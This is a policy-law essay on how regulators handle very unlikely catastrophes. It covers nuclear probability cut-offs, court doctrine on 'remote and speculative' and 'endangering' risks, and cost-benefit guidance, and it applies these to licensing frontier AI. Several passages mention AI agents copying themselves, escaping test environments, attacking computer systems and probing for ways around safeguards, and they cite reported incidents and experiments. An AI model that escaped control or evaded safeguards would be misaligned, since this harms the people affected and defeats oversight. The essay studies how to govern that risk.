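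A probability cut-off is useful because an engineer can always imagine one more failure. But it works only if someone can estimate very small probabilities well enough to tell whether an accident falls above or below the cut-off.

### Where one in a million came from

Before anyone could calculate the chance of a nuclear disaster, experts wanted it to be one in a million. Wellock (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, traces the figure to 1950 in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Safety advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, were worried about an explosive accident at the government's Hanford reactors. They said a probability that low would dispel their concern. A 1957 government study estimated that a reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. After polling experts, the commission put the chance at around one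 in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that no one would ever know the exact figure.

Early attempts to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident gave very different answers. In the 1960s one contractor estimated from limited operating data that such an accident could happen as often as once in 500 years of operation. A second method gave a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. General Electric put the chance of an accident in which a reactor failed to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the commission's staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts.

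That dispute led the staff to set an informal goal of one in a million a year for a major accident from any cause, and one in ten million for any single type. Each type needs a stricter limit because small risks add up. A hundred types of accident, each just below one in a million, would together have a probability of nearly one in 10,000 a year. Wellock points out that checking whether reactors met such goals would take generations of operating experience.

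### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis report

The first serious attempt to calculate the risk was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. No American commercial reactor of the water-cooled type they studied had ever had a meltdown, so his team built up the probability from smaller failures in two steps:

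1. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system then works or fails.
2. A fault tree estimates how often a safety system fails, using records of broken pumps, pipes and valves and of mistakes by operators and maintenance workers.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts. The chance of both is 1 in 100,000 a year if the failures are independent. But if whatever breaks the pipe also tends to disable the cooling (a common-cause failure), the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000 a year.

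The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, far higher than the expected one in a million. It also found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic accidents regulators had worried about. But it estimated that most meltdowns would harm few people, and that someone living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in an accident. It estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

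An outside review led by the physicist Harold Lewis mainly criticised that uncertainty range. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. But they were sure that the study had "greatly understated" the possible error, because data were often missing, the statistics were poor, and nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures. The study also erred in the other direction, for example by giving little credit to operators who improvise during an accident.

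The margin of error in an estimate can affect whether a risk falls below a cut-off. Suppose an expert estimates a risk at 1 in 10 million and the cut-off is 1 in a million. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of five, the risk is at most 1 in 2 million, and the accident can be left out of the analysis. If it could be wrong by a factor of 50, the risk might be 1 in 200,000, five times the cut-off.

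In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress, that it no longer considered the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It kept the method, which Lewis and colleagues had called sound. Staff could use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They could estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis.

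Two months later, a stuck valve and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified this kind of accident as important, so its method had found a real weakness even though its total was unreliable.

Some in the industry thought Lewis had been too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the contractor Science Applications, argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. But it also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so it agreed with Lewis that the study had understated its uncertainty, which is the point that matters most for a cut-off.

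### Fighter jets over Skull Valley

A dispute in Utah shows what can happen when an estimate falls close to the limit. In 1997 a group of electric utilities called Private Fuel Storage applied to store used reactor fuel in up to 4,000 steel and concrete casks on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians. The Air Force flew F-16 fighter jets down the valley about 7,000 times a year, and the state of Utah argued that one might crash into the casks.

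The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the limit for this site at one in a million a year. The limit for reactors was stricter, at one in ten million, because an accident at a reactor would do more harm than one involving a cask. The application would probably have failed under the reactor limit. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Partial Initial Decision* (2003), the company seemed ready to concede that a crash was credible if that limit applied.

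The board, a panel of three administrative judges, used the commission's standard formula:

P = C × N × A / w

P is the yearly chance of a crash into the site, C is the number of crashes per mile flown, N is the number of flights a year, A is the area of the site and w is the width of the airway. P came to 4.29 in a million, more than four times the limit.

The company wanted to reduce this figure by about 85 percent, arguing that a pilot about to eject would steer away from the casks. Its experts, three former senior Air Force officers, said that pilots would still have control of the aircraft in 90 percent of crashes, and that 95 percent of those pilots would avoid the site. The board accepted the 90 percent figure but not the 95 percent figure, which relied on the officers' opinion of how people behave under extreme stress. Even if only about 85 percent of pilots with control avoided the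 site, that would have been enough to bring the risk just below the limit. But the company had the burden of proof, and the board refused to approve the licence.

The company then argued that most crashes would not break open the steel canister inside a cask. The board agreed by two votes to one after a 16-day hearing, closed to keep the details from terrorists. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum* (2005) called the case close. The table shows how much the answer depended on the method.

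| Method | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Standard formula for a crash into the site | 4.29 in a million |
| The same, with the company's credit for pilots steering away | About 0.6 in a million |
| Crash that opens a canister, if at most 20% of crashes do so | At most 0.86 in a million |
| The company's own calculation of that risk | 0.74 in a million |
| Utah's expert on the same risk | At least 2 in a million |

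The majority also made a rough check of the company's estimate that more than 80 percent of crashes would be harmless. About 57 percent of past crashes had followed a pattern too slow to open a canister, and in another 10 percent the plane had dropped almost flat to the ground. At least two-thirds of crashes should therefore be harmless, which made the company's estimate plausible. If the other third all opened canisters, however, the risk would be 1.4 in a million, which is over the limit.

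Judge Peter Lam dissented because there was so little data. Only 15 of the company's 57 crash reports recorded the speed of impact, and the company had estimated the other speeds statistically. When the board asked for a calculation using only the 15 recorded speeds, the result was over the limit, but its error was too large for it to be reliable.

The majority replied that the calculation was designed to overstate the danger. For example, it assumed that every crash would be a direct hit at the worst point on a cask, and one expert thought this inflated the risk about fivefold. This is a better reason for approving the site than the figure of 0.86, because there were too few recorded speeds to distinguish 0.86 from 1.2, whereas a fivefold margin leaves room for a fairly large error.

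A weakness of any cut-off is that an applicant has a strong reason to keep refining an estimate that is too high, but little reason to continue once it falls just below the limit. In the Skull Valley case, Utah countered this incentive with its own experts and simulations. The board praised the state and wrote that the issue had been studied much more thoroughly as a result.

The final number covered only the type of accident the parties had agreed to argue about. Utah later pointed out that a crash might damage a cask's outer shield without opening the canister, which could still expose people to radiation. In the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2005), all three judges held that Utah had not properly raised this at the hearing, though they suggested how the commission could examine it separately. The commission authorised the licence by three votes to one that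 September, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Denies Utah's Final Appeals* (2005). The company never built the facility.

### When courts let an agency leave an accident out

The Skull Valley limit was a safety rule for facility design, whereas environmental review under NEPA has no numerical limit. Courts have let agencies leave out dangers that are "remote and speculative", but have disagreed about what that phrase means.

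The Supreme Court was lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. The Court unanimously upheld this, and said a reviewing court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, and it had balanced this optimistic assumption with cautious ones elsewhere.

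An agency has to assess how likely an accident is before it can claim deference for a decision not to analyse it. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused to consider design changes that would limit the harm from a severe accident at a nuclear plant near Philadelphia. It relied on a general policy statement that existing plants were safe enough. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held that the commission could not rely on the statement instead of studying the plant. The commission had not found that a severe accident there was remote and speculative.

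After the attacks of September 11, 2001, courts had to decide whether the same phrase covered terrorism. The commission argued that an attack on a nuclear site was too far removed from its decision to grant a licence, and that nobody could calculate its probability. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a case about fuel storage in California, the Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. It held that the commission could not categorically refuse to consider attacks, and that being unable to quantify the risk was not a sufficient reason to ignore it.

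The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), a case about renewing a reactor's licence. It reasoned that an attack from the air would require a crime by a third party and a failure by every agency responsible for preventing it. The court relied on *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency need study an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a physical change in the environment.

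In *Thinking About the "Practically Unthinkable"* (2011), the lawyer Adam White agrees with the Third Circuit. He counts five steps between a licence and the damage from an attack, and argues that the Ninth Circuit merged several of them. But *Metropolitan Edison* was about whether fear of an accident would harm the neighbours' health, and the Supreme Court said that the effects of an actual accident would be "an entirely different case". The Ninth Circuit's reading fits that statement better. White's opening example also supports taking remote events seriously. Before the 2011 tsunami, a report on managing accidents at Japan's Fukushima plant called a severe accident "practically unthinkable".

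The Supreme Court has not resolved this circuit split, which would affect claims about AI. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, an agency could leave out of its analysis the danger that a terrorist will use its AI model to make a weapon, because the terrorist's crime comes between the agency's decision and the harm. The agency would find it harder to leave out a failure by its own AI agents, because that can cause harm without anyone committing a crime.

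The clearest rule for rare disasters comes from *New York v. NRC* (2012), where the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must consider probability and consequences together, and may skip the consequences only if the probability is effectively zero. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concluded that storing used fuel at reactor sites for decades after the reactors closed would have no significant effect. It had dismissed fires in the storage pools as very unlikely, without examining what a fire would do.

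A regulator can defend a probability cut-off if it chose the cut-off with the size of the possible harm in mind. The Skull Valley method also ignored consequences once the probability was low enough, but the commission had already taken them into account when it set a looser limit for casks than for reactors. In *New York*, the commission had no such limit and treated "very unlikely" as reason enough not to consider the consequences. Since *Seven County* (2025), judges would probably defer more to an agency's choice of how deeply to study a pool fire, but an agency that ignored the consequences entirely would still have trouble defending its choice as reasonable.

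### Decisions without a number

Reviewers of a laboratory in Boston had much less data than nuclear engineers and demanded a description of the worst case. Boston University wanted to study the most dangerous pathogens, such as Ebola, in a densely populated part of the city. The environmental report for the state used a release of anthrax as its worst case, which can kill but does not normally spread from person to person. Ten residents sued, and in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007) the highest court in Massachusetts held that the state should not have accepted a report that left out the release of a contagious pathogen.

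The National Institutes of Health, which was helping to pay for the laboratory, wrote a further study. In 2007 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that this study was not "sound and credible", partly because it had not properly developed the worst cases. The institutes started again and in 2012 published a much larger assessment that covered 13 pathogens and modelled how outbreaks could spread. A federal judge upheld it the following year.

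The reviewers' objection to anthrax also applies to AI. A report on AI agents could describe a serious attack on one company as the worst case and leave out an agent that copies itself to other computers. The harm from such an agent, like that from a contagious disease, would depend on how far it spread, and studying the attack on one company would reveal little about that.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the same problem as a question of basic rights in its 1978 Kalkar decision, on whether the law that allowed a fast breeder nuclear reactor was constitutional. The court held that the constitution does not require lawmakers to rule out every danger with absolute certainty, because that would prohibit almost any use of technology. The state must prevent harm as far as current science and technology require. Any danger that remains beyond the limits of "practical reason" is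 a residual risk that all citizens have to bear.

This test is stricter than it sounds, because the authorities must refuse the licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it. The standard also rises as scientists learn more. Its weakness is that "practical reason" does not specify whether 1 in 100,000 is low enough, so officials decide that in each case. For AI, the test would depend on scientists agreeing about which precautions are necessary, and at present they often disagree.

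### Would a numerical cut-off work for AI?

Nuclear cut-offs depended on conditions that AI only partly meets.

| What helped in nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Failure records for parts such as pumps and valves | None for the parts of a model, though researchers can measure how often a whole model misbehaves in a test |
| Designs that stay in use for decades | Developers often replace a model within months |
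| An independent regulator that can refuse a licence | None in the United States, though the European Commission has some enforcement powers |
| A bottleneck, since a large release of radiation requires melted fuel | None that covers every route to disaster |
| A focus on accidents, with deliberate attacks handled separately | Agents can look for ways around a safeguard |

US nuclear power had no independent regulator until 1974, when Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because people doubted that an agency promoting reactors would regulate them strictly. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission later withdrew its support for its best-known risk estimate after outside reviewers criticised it. No comparable body can overrule an AI developer that calculates its own risk and compares it with its own limit.

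The last row of the table may be the hardest to fix. Engineers can predict a pump's failures from its past record because a pump does not search for a way to fail. But failure rates measured before the Hugging Face attackers found their message board would have been of little use afterward.

One advantage AI has over nuclear power is that testers can run a model millions of times. If three million independent runs produced no attack, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in a million per run, provided the model behaved the same way in real use. But a low rate per run can still mean a high rate per year. If customers ran the model ten million times a day, the same test result would be consistent with up to ten attacks a day.

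The size of the possible harm also makes a limit hard to set. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made its limit ten times looser for casks because the harm would be smaller, so a larger harm should require a stricter limit. The largest accident in the *Reactor Safety Study* would kill 3,300 people, and an AI disaster that killed 10 million would be about 3,000 times worse. If the reactor limit of 1 in 10 million a year were tightened in proportion, the limit for AI would be about 1 in 30 billion a year. No test or argument could show that a model met that limit, so the regulator would have to ban every model or accept numbers that nobody could check.

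An AI regulator could still use probability cut-offs for ordinary failures whose frequency is well documented, such as a power cut that disables a monitoring system. For other failures, the instructions the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its staff in 1979 are a better model than its one-in-a-million limit. Testers can often show that one safeguard stops ten times as many attacks as another, even when they cannot say how likely a catastrophe is with either. A regulator could require the better safeguard on that evidence. It should not let a developer leave a catastrophe out of its analysis because the developer has calculated a very low probability for it.

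## What an agency must show before it regulates an uncertain danger

An agency usually needs better evidence to restrict a product over a possible disaster than to study the danger, because a restriction can put a company out of business, while a study mostly uses the agency's own time and money. How much better the evidence must be depends largely on the wording of the statute. American courts have let regulators act on suggestive evidence under laws about "endangering" the public, but under a workplace safety law, the Supreme Court required a finding that the risk was significant.

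### Fibres in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. The federal government, three states and several environmental groups sued, arguing that the waste contained fibres nearly identical to asbestos. Workers who breathe asbestos dust have higher rates of lung cancer and modestly higher rates of stomach and bowel cancer, perhaps because they cough up fibres and swallow them. People in Duluth and other towns drank the lake water, but nobody knew whether the fibres in it could cause cancer.

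The trial lasted 139 days and produced conflicting calculations. An expert for the plaintiffs estimated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two-thirds as many fibres in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. He assumed twice the average concentration the judge found. A company expert calculated that people would have to drink far more contaminated water for 60 years to match a worker's exposure. A third expert, Dr Brown, said that as a scientist he could not draw a conclusion either way, but as a doctor he would keep the fibres out of the drinking water.

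The trial judge ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which effectively closed it. On appeal, in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit accepted that harm was not more likely than not but still found "a reasonable medical concern for the public health". That was enough under a water pollution law that covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The court ordered the company to end the pollution but gave it reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land. An immediate shutdown would have stopped a plant that produced 12 percent of the country's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on Taconite*.

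The same medical concern was not enough to show a violation of the company's state permit, which prohibited "material adverse effects" on the water. The trial judge had treated the concern as proof of a violation, but ELR's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976) reports that the Eighth Circuit rejected that reasoning and upheld the fines because the waste had discoloured the lake.

### How far "endanger" goes

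*Reserve Mining* was a lawsuit, so the judges weighed the medical evidence themselves. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to an EPA rule and let a graver harm justify action at a lower probability. It interpreted "will endanger" partly by comparing it with wording Congress had used elsewhere. Another section of the same law, the Clean Air Act, covered pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, which the court read as requiring actual harm. Other statutes required proof that something would "clearly endanger" people or pose an "imminent and substantial endangerment". Congress had left those qualifiers out of the section on fuel additives, so the court accepted a significant risk of harm as enough to justify regulation.

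The majority also said that an agency may rely on suspected relationships between facts, on trends, and on theoretical projections from imperfect data, but may not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The Ethyl Corporation had argued that plagues and storms are known to do damage, whereas lead from cars was not. The judges replied that a lack of past disasters to learn from does not make an unprecedented threat harmless. An agency regulating AI could give almost the same answer.

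Another part of the ruling would help an agency concerned about bioweapons. Ethyl wanted the EPA to prove that lead from petrol was dangerous by itself, but the court let the EPA count it on top of the lead people absorbed from food, paint and dust, as long as petrol added significantly to the total. By the same reasoning, an AI agency would have to show that a model added significantly to the help already available to someone making a weapon, not that the model could teach someone to make one from scratch.

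The dissenters had a good point about how the EPA chose its evidence. The EPA concluded that a significant number of urban adults had too much lead in their blood, even though a study of 1,935 adults in seven cities had found at most three with elevated levels. By the dissenters' account, the agency never explained why it set that result aside. An AI agency could make the same mistake by citing the UK institute's experiments with Claude Mythos 5 without discussing the models that never attacked anyone in those experiments.

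### The Benzene case

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court demanded more of an agency in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence about its effects at 10 parts per million or less. OSHA assumed as a matter of policy that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe and left industry to prove otherwise.

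The Court struck the limit down by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote the main opinion for the winning side, a plurality opinion because no majority agreed with all of its reasoning. He held that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk to health.

Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. The second risk is a million times larger, and Stevens left the agency to decide, in the first instance, where to draw the line between them.

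The two examples also use different units, risk per drink and risk from regular exposure. If 250 million people each took four such drinks a day, a one-in-a-billion risk per drink would kill about one person every day. An agency that calls a risk significant or insignificant should first say whether it is measuring the risk per use, per year or over a lifetime.

Stevens did not require scientific certainty or an exact probability. He also let OSHA interpret the data using cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, and so risk overprotecting workers rather than underprotecting them. He gave OSHA this latitude because Congress had told it to use the "best available evidence". Evidence about a new hazard will be incomplete, and an agency that had to wait for complete evidence could not act until workers had died.

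OSHA could have interpreted the data by assuming, for example, that the risk falls in a straight line from the high doses scientists had studied to the low doses they had not. But it could not assume that benzene was dangerous at any dose and skip the question of how dangerous. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers, which is not far from Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA had rejected this testimony instead of building on it. In 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, with its own estimates of the risk.

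Two of the justices who voted against OSHA wrote separately. Justice Powell said the agency could rely on expert opinion when nobody could reasonably calculate the risk, but that it also had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The following year, the Court rejected that cost-benefit requirement for rules on toxic substances. Justice Rehnquist thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide how much a statistical life was worth. The Court has not adopted that position, and in 2025 it upheld another broad grant of power to an agency.

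*Ethyl* and the Benzene case both turned on a "significant" risk, and both allowed imperfect evidence. They differ most when experts disagree about whether there is any danger at all. The decision-maker from the first section is 40 percent sure that an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of killing 10 million people, and otherwise thinks the risk is zero. Under *Ethyl*, an agency with those beliefs could combine everything it knew into an overall risk of 4 in 1,000 and act on it. Under the Benzene test, it would have to show that a significant risk is more likely than not to exist, and 40 percent is too low. The agency might still win by adopting the worried experts' reading of the data as a cautious assumption, but a court could reply that this assumes what the agency has to prove.

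### When an agency prefers not to act

An agency can also use uncertainty as an excuse for not regulating. In 2003 the EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it considered the science unsettled. It also had policy reasons, which the U.S. Supreme Court listed in *Massachusetts v. EPA*: the government already had voluntary programmes, and regulation might make it harder for the President to persuade developing countries to cut their emissions.

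The majority held that these reasons had nothing to do with the statute's question of whether the gases could "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The EPA could decline to answer only if the uncertainty was so profound that the agency could not make a reasoned judgment. Justice Scalia complained in dissent that this left the agency with a single permissible reason for delay (U.S. Supreme Court, 2007).

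The EPA then found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012. The agency rescinded the finding in February 2026, relying mainly on a new reading of the Clean Air Act under which Congress never authorised it to regulate car emissions because of global climate change. States and environmental groups challenged the rescission in court. Relying on a statutory argument was risky because, since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means. But it let the agency avoid having to show that the science had become profoundly uncertain, which would have been very difficult.

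*Massachusetts v. EPA* is of little direct help to someone who wants a federal agency to regulate AI. The ruling relied on a statute that ordered the EPA to set standards for any car pollutant it judged dangerous. No federal statute imposes a comparable duty for frontier models.

### The European test

The precautionary principle in European Union law allows regulators to act before a danger is proven. The leading judgment on how much evidence they need is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), from the court now called the General Court. Farmers had been adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew the drug's authorisation over concerns that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, that the resistance would spread to people, and that related medicines would stop working. Pfizer, the only producer,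 sued.

The court held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that nobody has scientifically verified. The authorities must first obtain a scientific risk assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. The data available at the time must adequately support the concern, but the authorities do not have to prove that the risk is real or how large it is. Politicians then decide how much risk is acceptable.

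The ban survived even though the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the dispute had begun. The court allowed the Council to disagree with the committee because the Council had given reasons of comparable scientific quality, drawn partly from other expert bodies. *Pfizer* is more lenient than the Benzene case because the Council did not have to show that a significant risk probably existed. Given the incidents of July 2026, a regulator could fairly easily meet the *Pfizer* test for the danger that AI agents will escape their controls and attack computer systems. A rule based only on theoretical arguments about extinction would be much easier to challenge on the ground that the risk is hypothetical.

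### Why averages fail for catastrophes

Besides satisfying the statute, most American agencies must compare the benefits and costs of their major rules. They usually do this by weighing expected gains against expected losses. This method works well for car accidents but much less well for catastrophes, where a few enormous losses can dominate the total.

Statisticians call such losses fat-tailed, meaning that extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives the example of share prices. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 was about 50 percent and the largest fall about 26 percent. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the extremes would have been about 16 and 15 percent. Pandemics, earthquakes and wars are fat-tailed too.

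The table shows how this affects an average. In each row, a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The rows differ only in how much rarer disasters become each time the death toll rises tenfold.

| Each disaster ten times deadlier is | Expected deaths a year, counting disasters of up to 1 million deaths | Counting disasters of up to 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
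| 100 times rarer | 11 | 11 |
| 10 times rarer | 40 | 70 |
| 5 times rarer | 150 | 1,270 |

In the first row, including the largest disasters barely changes the result. In the last row, including them increases it more than eightfold, and disasters that kill at least a million people account for about 94 percent of the total. A 30-year record would have only about a 0.3 percent chance of containing a disaster that large. An agency could therefore have decades of good data on small accidents and still not know which row applies.

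The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is an extreme case of this problem. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer you are, so the harm from a catastrophe grows without limit as it leaves people with closer to nothing. If the probability of such outcomes shrinks slowly enough as they get worse, the expected harm is infinite, and society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention. Phillips-Robins replies that the loss can't be infinite, because nothing is worse than extinction and people do accept small risks of death in exchange for other things. But if an analyst limits the loss, the expected harm depends heavily on where the limit is set.

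### What the White House tells agencies to do

The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to agencies on regulatory analysis, has only a short passage on risks that nobody can quantify. The passage allows an agency to describe several plausible scenarios without giving their probabilities, and suggests doing more research first if the uncertainty could change the conclusion. It does not explain how to choose the scenarios or what to do with them.

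The 2003 version also tells agencies to discount future benefits and costs, normally at both 3 and 7 percent a year. Preventing a $1 trillion loss a century from now is worth about $52 billion today at 3 percent and about $1.2 billion at 7 percent. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the circular and lowered the default rate to 2 percent, which raises the value to about $138 billion. The new version also let agencies consider people's aversion to risk. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which agencies now use.

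The discount rate matters less for AI than for climate change if the AI disaster would come soon. For a loss ten years away, lowering the rate from 7 percent to 2 percent raises the present value by only about 60 percent. The probability of an AI disaster is uncertain by a much larger factor, so the lack of detailed guidance on unquantified risks is the more serious problem.

### Two proposals for catastrophic risks

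In September 2022, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, published two proposals for filling that gap. Both would change Circular A-4, but they differ on whether some probabilities are unknowable.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, thinks some are. He would reuse the 1986 NEPA wording on missing information and unlikely catastrophes, which agencies and courts already knew, and add specific methods for making a decision. The simplest of these is called α-maxmin. The agency identifies the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, then gives the worst a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and the best the remaining weight:

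Score = α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome)

The agency chooses the policy with the highest score. Farber likes the method because α is a measure of pessimism that politicians and the public can understand and argue about, and because the method counts the benefits that might be lost by taking a precaution.

Suppose a rule on AI would reduce the worst outcome from a $10 trillion loss to a $2 trillion loss, and the best from a $500 billion gain to a $400 billion gain. The agency should adopt the rule if α is above about 1.2 percent, so almost any pessimism is enough. Now suppose the industry persuades the agency that the best outcome without the rule is a $20 trillion gain from new medicines, and that the rule would cut it to $12 trillion. The agency should then adopt the rule only if α is above 50 percent. The result depends mostly on which outcomes the agency counts as plausible,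 which the formula doesn't determine. Worst-case analysis has long faced this objection, but with this formula opponents of a rule can exaggerate the best outcome just as supporters can exaggerate the worst.

Farber's other suggestion partly avoids this. In robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, analysts use a computer to test each policy under hundreds or thousands of assumptions. They look for policies that do reasonably well under most of them, and for the conditions in which each policy fails. But the method requires a model of how the policy affects the danger, and for AI there isn't a good one yet. The case for using the NEPA wording in Circular A-4 has also weakened since the White House withdrew that wording in 2025, because adopting it would no longer save agencies much work.

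Phillips-Robins rejects the idea that probabilities can be unknowable, at least for policymakers, because even a decision to do nothing implies an estimate. He wants agencies to quantify the benefits and costs of catastrophic risks as far as possible. But if the result depends on a tiny, uncertain probability of an enormous loss, the agency must also make a convincing case in words. His proposed principles would stop agencies from ignoring a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. A proposed executive order would also require them to report on catastrophic risks every year.

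The case in words is meant to prevent what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of saving everyone outweighs a near-certainty of saving thousands. Phillips-Robins argues that extravagant claims deserve extra suspicion. An estimate that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but an estimate of billions suggests an error in the calculation. Although this is sensible advice about most policies, an agency that applied it mechanically would dismiss a real threat to billions of people.

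The more practical objection is that he never specifies what makes a case good enough when it is made in words rather than numbers. An agency that dislikes the numbers could argue persuasively for the opposite result, and a reviewing court would have little basis for judging the argument. The requirement would work better if the agency had to name the evidence for each step in the path to disaster and say what evidence would change its mind. That would also answer much of Farber's concern, because readers could see which steps rested on data and which on guesses.

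### Applying the tests to a licence for frontier models

Suppose Congress creates an agency to license frontier models. The agency bars developers from training one until outside testers have confirmed that the developer's agents cannot escape their test environment. As evidence, the agency cites the attack on Hugging Face, the UK institute's experiments and conflicting expert forecasts. If developers challenged the rule, the outcome would depend largely on which of these phrases Congress had used.

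| Words in the statute | What the agency would have to show | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Models that "have an adverse effect" on public safety | Harm that has already happened | Might support a rule against cyberattacks, but not one based on catastrophe |
| Models that pose an "imminent hazard" | A substantial likelihood of serious harm within a year or two | Fails, unless cyberattacks count as serious enough |
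| Models that present "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" | That such a risk more likely than not exists | Close |
| Models that "will endanger the public" | A significant risk, judged by probability and severity together | Probably upheld |
| No licence "unless the applicant shows" that the model is acceptably safe | That the applicant has not shown it | Probably upheld |

The time limit in the second row comes from a pesticide case quoted in *Ethyl*, where the D.C. Circuit counted a hazard as imminent if serious harm was likely before ordinary proceedings could finish. This definition is useful for AI because it compares how soon harm is likely with how long the agency needs to deal with it.

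In the third row, much depends on whether the risk must be significant to each individual or to the population as a whole. A 1 in 1,000 chance over ten years of a disaster that kills 10 million people is a risk of only about 1 in 800,000 to each person on Earth. That is far below the level Stevens thought a reasonable person would act on, even though it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths across the population. The benzene statute protected individual employees, so it was natural to measure the risk to each person there. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing "a significant risk to the public as a whole". It could instead tell the agency to define the term, which would also give the agency more protection under *Loper Bright*. The word "material" in California's SB 53 leaves a similar question open.

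The last row, which puts the burden of proof on developers, would help the agency most. Justice Stevens acknowledged in the Benzene case that Congress sometimes makes a company prove its product safe, and he ruled against OSHA partly because Congress had not done so for workplaces. If developers had the burden, disagreement among experts would be a reason to deny a licence rather than a reason to strike down the rule. That burden could also keep useful models off the market when nobody has evidence that they are dangerous, so Congress should specify what proof of safety is enough.

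A rule that passes every test of risk could still fail if the statute requires the agency to consider cost. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the EPA had to consider cost before it could find regulation of power plants "appropriate and necessary". A licensing statute with that phrase would require the agency to weigh delayed medicines and lost business against a disaster whose expected harm nobody can calculate reliably. An agency that required testing of an isolated environment could justify its rule at a much lower probability of disaster than one that banned frontier models outright, because testing costs much less than abandoning a model.

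Congress might also copy a less noticed part of the statute at issue in *Ethyl*. Before the EPA could prohibit a fuel additive, it had to find that whatever replaced the additive would not be equally dangerous. A similar clause would require an AI agency to consider whether developers would respond to the rule by moving training abroad or customers would switch to models with weaker safeguards. The agency in this example could probably answer those questions for a testing requirement, but would have much more trouble answering them for a ban.

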